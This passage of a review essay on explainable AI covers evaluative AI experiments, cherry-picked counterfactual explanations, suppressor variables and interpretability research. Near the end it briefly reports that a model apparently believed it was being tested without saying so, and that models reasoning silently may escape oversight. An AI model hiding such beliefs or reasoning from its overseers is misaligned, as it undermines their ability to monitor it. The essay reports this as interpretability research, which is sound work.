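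Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four individuals and asked how likely each was to earn more than the median income. The evaluative AI group could click one button for evidence that the person earned more than the median and another for evidence against it. Their average score was the worst at 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI made decisions worse. It did add about ten seconds to each decision compared with working without help.

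| | House prices | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 302 in three groups | 375 in five groups |
| Decisions per person | 12, with three options | 4, with two options |
| Evidence in the evaluative AI group | visible from the start | behind two buttons |
| Model's accuracy | 6 of 12 houses, by design | 15 of 20 people |
| Score with evaluative AI | 0.267 | 0.230 |
| Score with recommendation and evidence | 0.290 | 0.201 |
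| Score with evidence alone | 0.295 | 0.185 |
| Score with recommendation alone | not tested | 0.173 |
| Score with no help | not tested | 0.200 |

The scores can be compared only within each experiment because the tasks differed. Despite their different names, Kornowicz's evidence-alone group was similar to the evaluative AI group in the house-price study, as both saw the evidence on both sides from the start. The evidence-alone group scored slightly better than his group with a recommendation and evidence, as Le and colleagues would predict, although this difference could be due to chance. The buttons may therefore have been part of the problem, since only 63% of his evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round. But they also gave people the control over information that Miller wanted them to have.

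The benefit also depends on the model's accuracy. In the house-price study, replacing the recommendation with evidence about every option reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 7. When the model is wrong half the time, this reduces the total number of these errors. If the effects stayed the same with a better model, they would cancel out once the model was right about 76% of the time. Above that level, showing the recommendation would lead to fewer errors of this kind. Kornowicz's model was right for 75% of the people in his sample, so by this rough calculation there would be almost no benefit. However, people might behave differently with a more accurate model.

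Neither experiment tested evaluative AI in the conditions Miller had in mind. The participants were not experts, and the most they could lose was a small bonus. Kornowicz's task also had only two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. The house-price study had no group working without help, so it cannot show whether evaluative AI was better than no AI. Kornowicz had such a group, but he had designed his experiment to detect medium-sized effects and could easily have missed a difference as small as the one Le and colleagues found.

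### A test in a hospital

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues studied experts making real decisions. They spent 18 months following the development of a Norwegian system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried it with nine infants.

The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians could not say. The developers then showed them predictions without explanations and watched their reactions. When the system predicted a 1% risk for one infant, a clinician who was slightly worried about the child asked to see what the prediction was based on. The developers had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video. They therefore added a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second part of the recording,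 so that clinicians could replay the parts with the highest risk and judge for themselves.

The eighth infant was the most informative case. The system predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

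Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as a form of evaluative AI because it let clinicians compare the system's output with their own judgment. It was only a partial version because the system gave a single prediction without setting out evidence for and against it. Clinicians also saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, which the hospital required as a condition of allowing the trial. The study shows how clinicians came to trust and use the system, but it did not measure whether their diagnoses became more accurate.

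## Whether an explanation suited to its listener stays true to the model

The Norwegian clinicians could check the system's prediction against the video, but someone refused a loan usually has nothing to check the bank's explanation against and relies on the bank to choose what to tell them. Miller found that people select a few causes out of many when they explain something, and a company can select the ones that serve its own interest.

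### True but misleading

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate the problem with an invented case. Bob decides on loans using a model with three features: income, gender and years worked. When he rejects Alice and she asks why, he tells her that the model would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and receives the loan. But changing only her gender to male would also have reversed the first decision. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, so by his own standard he should have told her about gender.

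Nothing Bob said is false, and a check of his statement against the model would find no error. What he did wrong was to choose it. Hinns and colleagues define this fault by starting with every explanation that the provider's models and methods could produce for a person x. The provider's criterion ranks them, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation e is cherry-picked if it is not at the top:

rank_x(e) > 1

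Bob's criterion ranks explanations by how many features they change, fewest first. The gender explanation changes one feature, while the one based on income and years worked changes two, so the explanation he gave Alice ranked second or lower.

The definition ignores motive, so Bob would be cherry-picking even if he had only been careless. It also assumes the criterion is sound. Suppose a lender announced in advance that it would mention only things applicants can change. It could follow its own ranking perfectly, and Alice would still never hear about gender.

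Research on how people explain things does not settle which criterion Bob should use. People like simple explanations, which favours gender. But Miller and colleagues cite evidence that when people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they tend to change things they consider controllable, which favours income.

The criticism targets counterfactual explanations, but contrastive explanations can be abused in the same way whenever several differences could answer the question, as with the spider and the beetle. Comparing two actual cases leaves less room for abuse, because the differences between them form a fixed list. Miller's fly and beetle differ in only one listed feature, so the explainer has no choice about which difference to give. A counterfactual has no such limit, since Bob could also have told Alice to earn €50,000 more if that would have been enough.

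### What auditors can find

Hinns and colleagues asked whether an outside auditor could detect cherry-picked explanations. An auditor who has the provider's full declared procedure can rerun it and check whether each explanation ranks first. In one example, an auditor who rechecked ten cases found nothing wrong, while one who rechecked 100 found eight explanations that were not the best available. Even a perfect match shows only that the explanation could have come from the declared procedure, because the auditor cannot know what else the provider tried.

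With less access, detection is harder because the same software can randomly give different counterfactuals on different runs. Hinns and colleagues ran one such program on census data, with and without permission to change sensitive features such as sex and marital status. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted version produced explanations that changed fewer features on average, which would normally count as better. Quality scores are therefore not a reliable way to detect the restriction. Applicants who pooled their explanations but had no access to the model or the method would have almost no chance of detecting it.

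Hinns and colleagues therefore want to limit the provider's choices in advance. They say software developers should let users control every source of randomness, and providers should publish all their settings. Auditors should rerun the procedure and test how much the results change with those settings. Regulators should agree on standards for each industry, including how to rank explanations. In banking, such a standard would help someone like Alice only if its ranking allowed explanations to mention gender.

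### Whether asking again helps

A defender of Miller's approach could reply that explanation is a conversation in which the listener chooses the foil and can ask another question if the first answer is unsatisfactory.

Alice first asks why Bob rejected her rather than accepting her, but this foil does not help because both explanations answer the question. She needs a narrower question, such as why he rejected her rather than a man with the same income and years of work. Gender is the only difference between the two applicants, so it is the only honest answer Bob can give. Follow-up questions can therefore defeat cherry-picking when the applicant suspects the real reason and the provider has to answer truthfully.

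Alice had no reason to suspect anything, though, because Bob's answer seemed reasonable. She could ask about every combination of features, but even a model with three features has seven combinations, and one with 20 has more than a million. Miller and colleagues themselves warned in 2017 that it may be hard to get a foil from the user. The question about gender can also miss discrimination. If the model used another feature that closely tracks gender, Bob could truthfully answer that changing gender alone would make no difference.

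Alice also cannot check what Bob tells her. An auditor who can run the model does not need to ask him, and could change the gender on thousands of applications to see which decisions change. Being able to ask again is most useful to someone who already has access to the model, and few applicants do.

### Acceptance and trust

Miller and colleagues wrote in 2017 that simple explanations that people understand and accept "may be more useful to establish trust, if this is the primary goal". Here they treat trust as a goal without asking whether the system deserves it. A critic could read the remark as an invitation to persuade, and it does leave room for persuasion, which Miller criticised in 2023 when he objected to explanations that only support the machine's answer. Miller and colleagues do ask for understanding as well as acceptance, and they recommend in the same paper Grice's rule that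 speakers should say only what they believe. These conditions rule out lying, but they allow Bob's answer, which was true, easy to understand and acceptable to Alice.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, agree with Miller that researchers' own interests drive too much of XAI. They define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, or picture of how something works. But they also warn that an explanation can fit too well, as when a doctor follows bad advice because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believes, even though the AI model works differently. This is a problem for Miller too, since agreement with existing beliefs is one of the qualities he says people look for in an explanation.

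They also distinguish cherry-picked explanations from unfaithful ones, which misdescribe the model. If a bank cites an applicant's unstable employment but its model does not use employment, the explanation is unfaithful. In another of their examples, a carmaker blames a crash of its self-driving car on poor roads and human error. Both causes may be real, but the explanation is cherry-picked because it leaves out the car's delayed braking.

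This paper shares three authors with the cherry-picking paper, and both rely on invented cases. They show how companies could mislead people with explanations, but not how often companies do so.

### Being right before being convincing

Many technical researchers conclude that an explanation must be faithful to the model before it matters whether people find it plausible.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) supports this view with a comparison from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found activity that appeared to be related to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular methods for explaining AI can likewise produce plausible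 explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are random. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, give its uncertainty and test it against alternatives. If people can find an explanation of an untrained network convincing, their approval is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should avoid this problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. A lender, for example, could use a short list of rules and show a rejected applicant the rule that led to the refusal. The lender could still choose which rule to mention, but an applicant or auditor with the full list could detect a misleading choice.

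Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) that neither faithfulness nor a simple model is enough. Their main example has two inputs. The first is the correct answer minus an unrelated quantity, and the second is that quantity itself. If the answer is 1 and the quantity is 5, the inputs are −4 and 5. The best model adds them to get 1, so it gives both inputs the same weight, although the second alone carries no information about the answer.

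Haufe and colleagues use the term "suppressor" for an input that is unrelated to the outcome but helps a model correct another input. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A medical model can then use age to correct the blood pressure reading. An explanation that lists age as important is right about the model, but a doctor could wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. Many popular explanation methods, including counterfactual explanations, can mislead in this way.

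The usual test of faithfulness does not detect the mistake. Researchers remove a feature listed as important in an explanation and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Removing the suppressor does make them worse, so the explanation passes. Haufe and colleagues doubt that interpretable models solve the problem, because the model in the example is already about as simple as a model can be.

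Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method to solve it. Researchers should test the method on artificial data for which they know the correct explanation. Haufe and colleagues consider human judgment important but insufficient, because an expert may reject a correct explanation that relies on a pattern nobody has noticed before.

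### Explaining the model or the world

Rudin disagrees with Haufe's team less than it seems. Rudin wants models whose workings people can see, and anyone can see how a model that adds two numbers works. The mistake is to treat a fact about the model as a fact about the disease.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, distinguish a narrow and a broad sense of XAI. In the narrow sense, explanation means, in Rudin's words, "an understanding of how a model works", as opposed to how the world works. In the broad sense, researchers also use XAI to find out what patterns in the data made a model successful, and what in the world produced those patterns. They argue that such explanations should meet the standards of science and make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

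Their example is scurvy. The British navy gave sailors lemons from 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed without explanation. One hypothesis was that any citrus juice would cure the disease. Another was that the cure depended on a substance that only fresh lemons contained in sufficient quantity. Both explained the early successes, but only the second explained why West Indian limes and boiled lemon juice failed. Researchers later identified the substance as vitamin C.

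To say how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, Boge and Mosig use a measure by the philosophers Schupbach and Sprenger:

explanatory power = [P(H if E) − P(H if not E)] ÷ [P(H if E) + P(H if not E)]

The measure of explanatory power runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the hypothesis H is irrelevant to the evidence E. An auditor could apply it to Bob's model. Suppose she suspects that the model treats women differently, and changes the gender on a batch of applications. If she would be 90% sure of her hypothesis after seeing decisions change, and 10% sure after seeing no change, its explanatory power is (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. In a good test, a rival hypothesis, such as that only income matters, predicts the opposite result.

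Miller's survey was mainly about everyday explanation, so Boge and Mosig's standard does not contradict it. An applicant cannot run experiments before accepting a bank's answer, but someone with access to the model can, and a company could test its explanations this way before giving them to customers.

### When the same calculation fools a model

A statement can be both true of a model and useless to a person. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show this by comparing counterfactual explanations with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. Both come from the same calculation. Given an input x that the model f labels y, the task is to find a new input x′ that:

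minimises the distance between x and x′, subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ is a different label

For a loan application, the result might be a higher income, but for a photograph it might be a pattern of changes too small for people to see that makes the model mislabel the picture with high confidence.

Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, gave two reasons for distinguishing these explanations from adversarial examples. The first was that adversarial examples usually spread tiny changes over many pixels, while a good explanation changes only a few features. Browne and Swift reply that researchers have fooled models by changing a single pixel. The second was that altered images do not represent possible situations. But such images can still fool a model after someone prints and photographs them.

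Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in meaning. People understand what it means to earn more, but they cannot tell from the redness of one pixel why a picture shows a building. This supports Miller, because a contrastive and selective answer still fails as an explanation if the listener has no concepts for its contents. It also limits his approach. If a model relies on patterns that people have no words for, an explanation in familiar terms will leave some of them out.

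### Looking inside the model

Browne and Swift thought that explaining neural networks would depend on finding human concepts inside them, and in 2020 the results were mixed. For instance, researchers had found a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

The question is still open. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that his team at the AI company Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's written output may become less able to catch problems. That makes inspecting the model's internal activity directly more urgent. Google DeepMind's team had also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as it explained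 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

One way to inspect a model's internal activity is to translate it into text, but the text can be plausible without being accurate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain real information. However, the training does not directly reward faithfulness, so parts of a description could be wrong. The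 team therefore checked its findings with other methods. In one audit, the descriptions indicated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

This research weakens Miller's assumption that when a program explains its own output, the causes of its decision are known with certainty. A computer can record every calculation in a large neural network, but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the raw numbers are opaque to a human reader. The research does not test Miller's claim that explanations should be contrastive, selective and social. Lindsey's team wants to catch misbehaviour in AI models, which is a different task from telling an applicant why a bank refused a loan. Someone with a complete account of the model would still have to decide what to tell the applicant.

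### Who the explanation is for

Specifying who needs the explanation resolves some of the dispute. Haufe and colleagues say that no single explanation can serve a developer, a regulator and a doctor, because each asks different questions.

| Who is asking | What they need to know | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which features the model uses, and how | A suppressor that looks like a cause |
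| Auditor | Whether gender or race affects decisions about many people | Explanations chosen by the provider |
| Affected person | Why the decision went against them, and whether they can change or challenge it | A true answer that leaves out the reason they could challenge |

Miller's findings matter most when explaining a decision to the person it affects, who has little time and may know nothing about machine learning. A developer can use a long technical explanation, and an auditor may learn more by running the model than by reading explanations of individual decisions.

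A disagreement remains over the order of work. Miller starts with how people explain things to each other. Haufe and colleagues also begin with users, but only to find out what those users need to know. They would then check that the method gives correct answers before fitting its explanations to how people think, and they consider it an open question whether one explanation can always be both correct and suited to its listener. It can in the case of age and blood pressure, where "the model used your age to adjust your blood pressure reading" is accurate and hardly harder to understand than the short but misleading "your age raised your score."

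The computer scientist Jessica Hullman thinks both sides often measure the wrong thing. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper she wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, she says that neither guaranteed faithfulness nor users' approval shows that an explanation helps with a task. Most explanations are calculated from the input and the model's output. A perfect reasoner who already knew how the inputs relate to the outcome would learn nothing from such explanations, so any benefit must come from helping people use information they would otherwise miss. Hullman and her co-authors propose first calculating how well the perfect reasoner could do the task, then testing how much closer the explanation brings people to that score.
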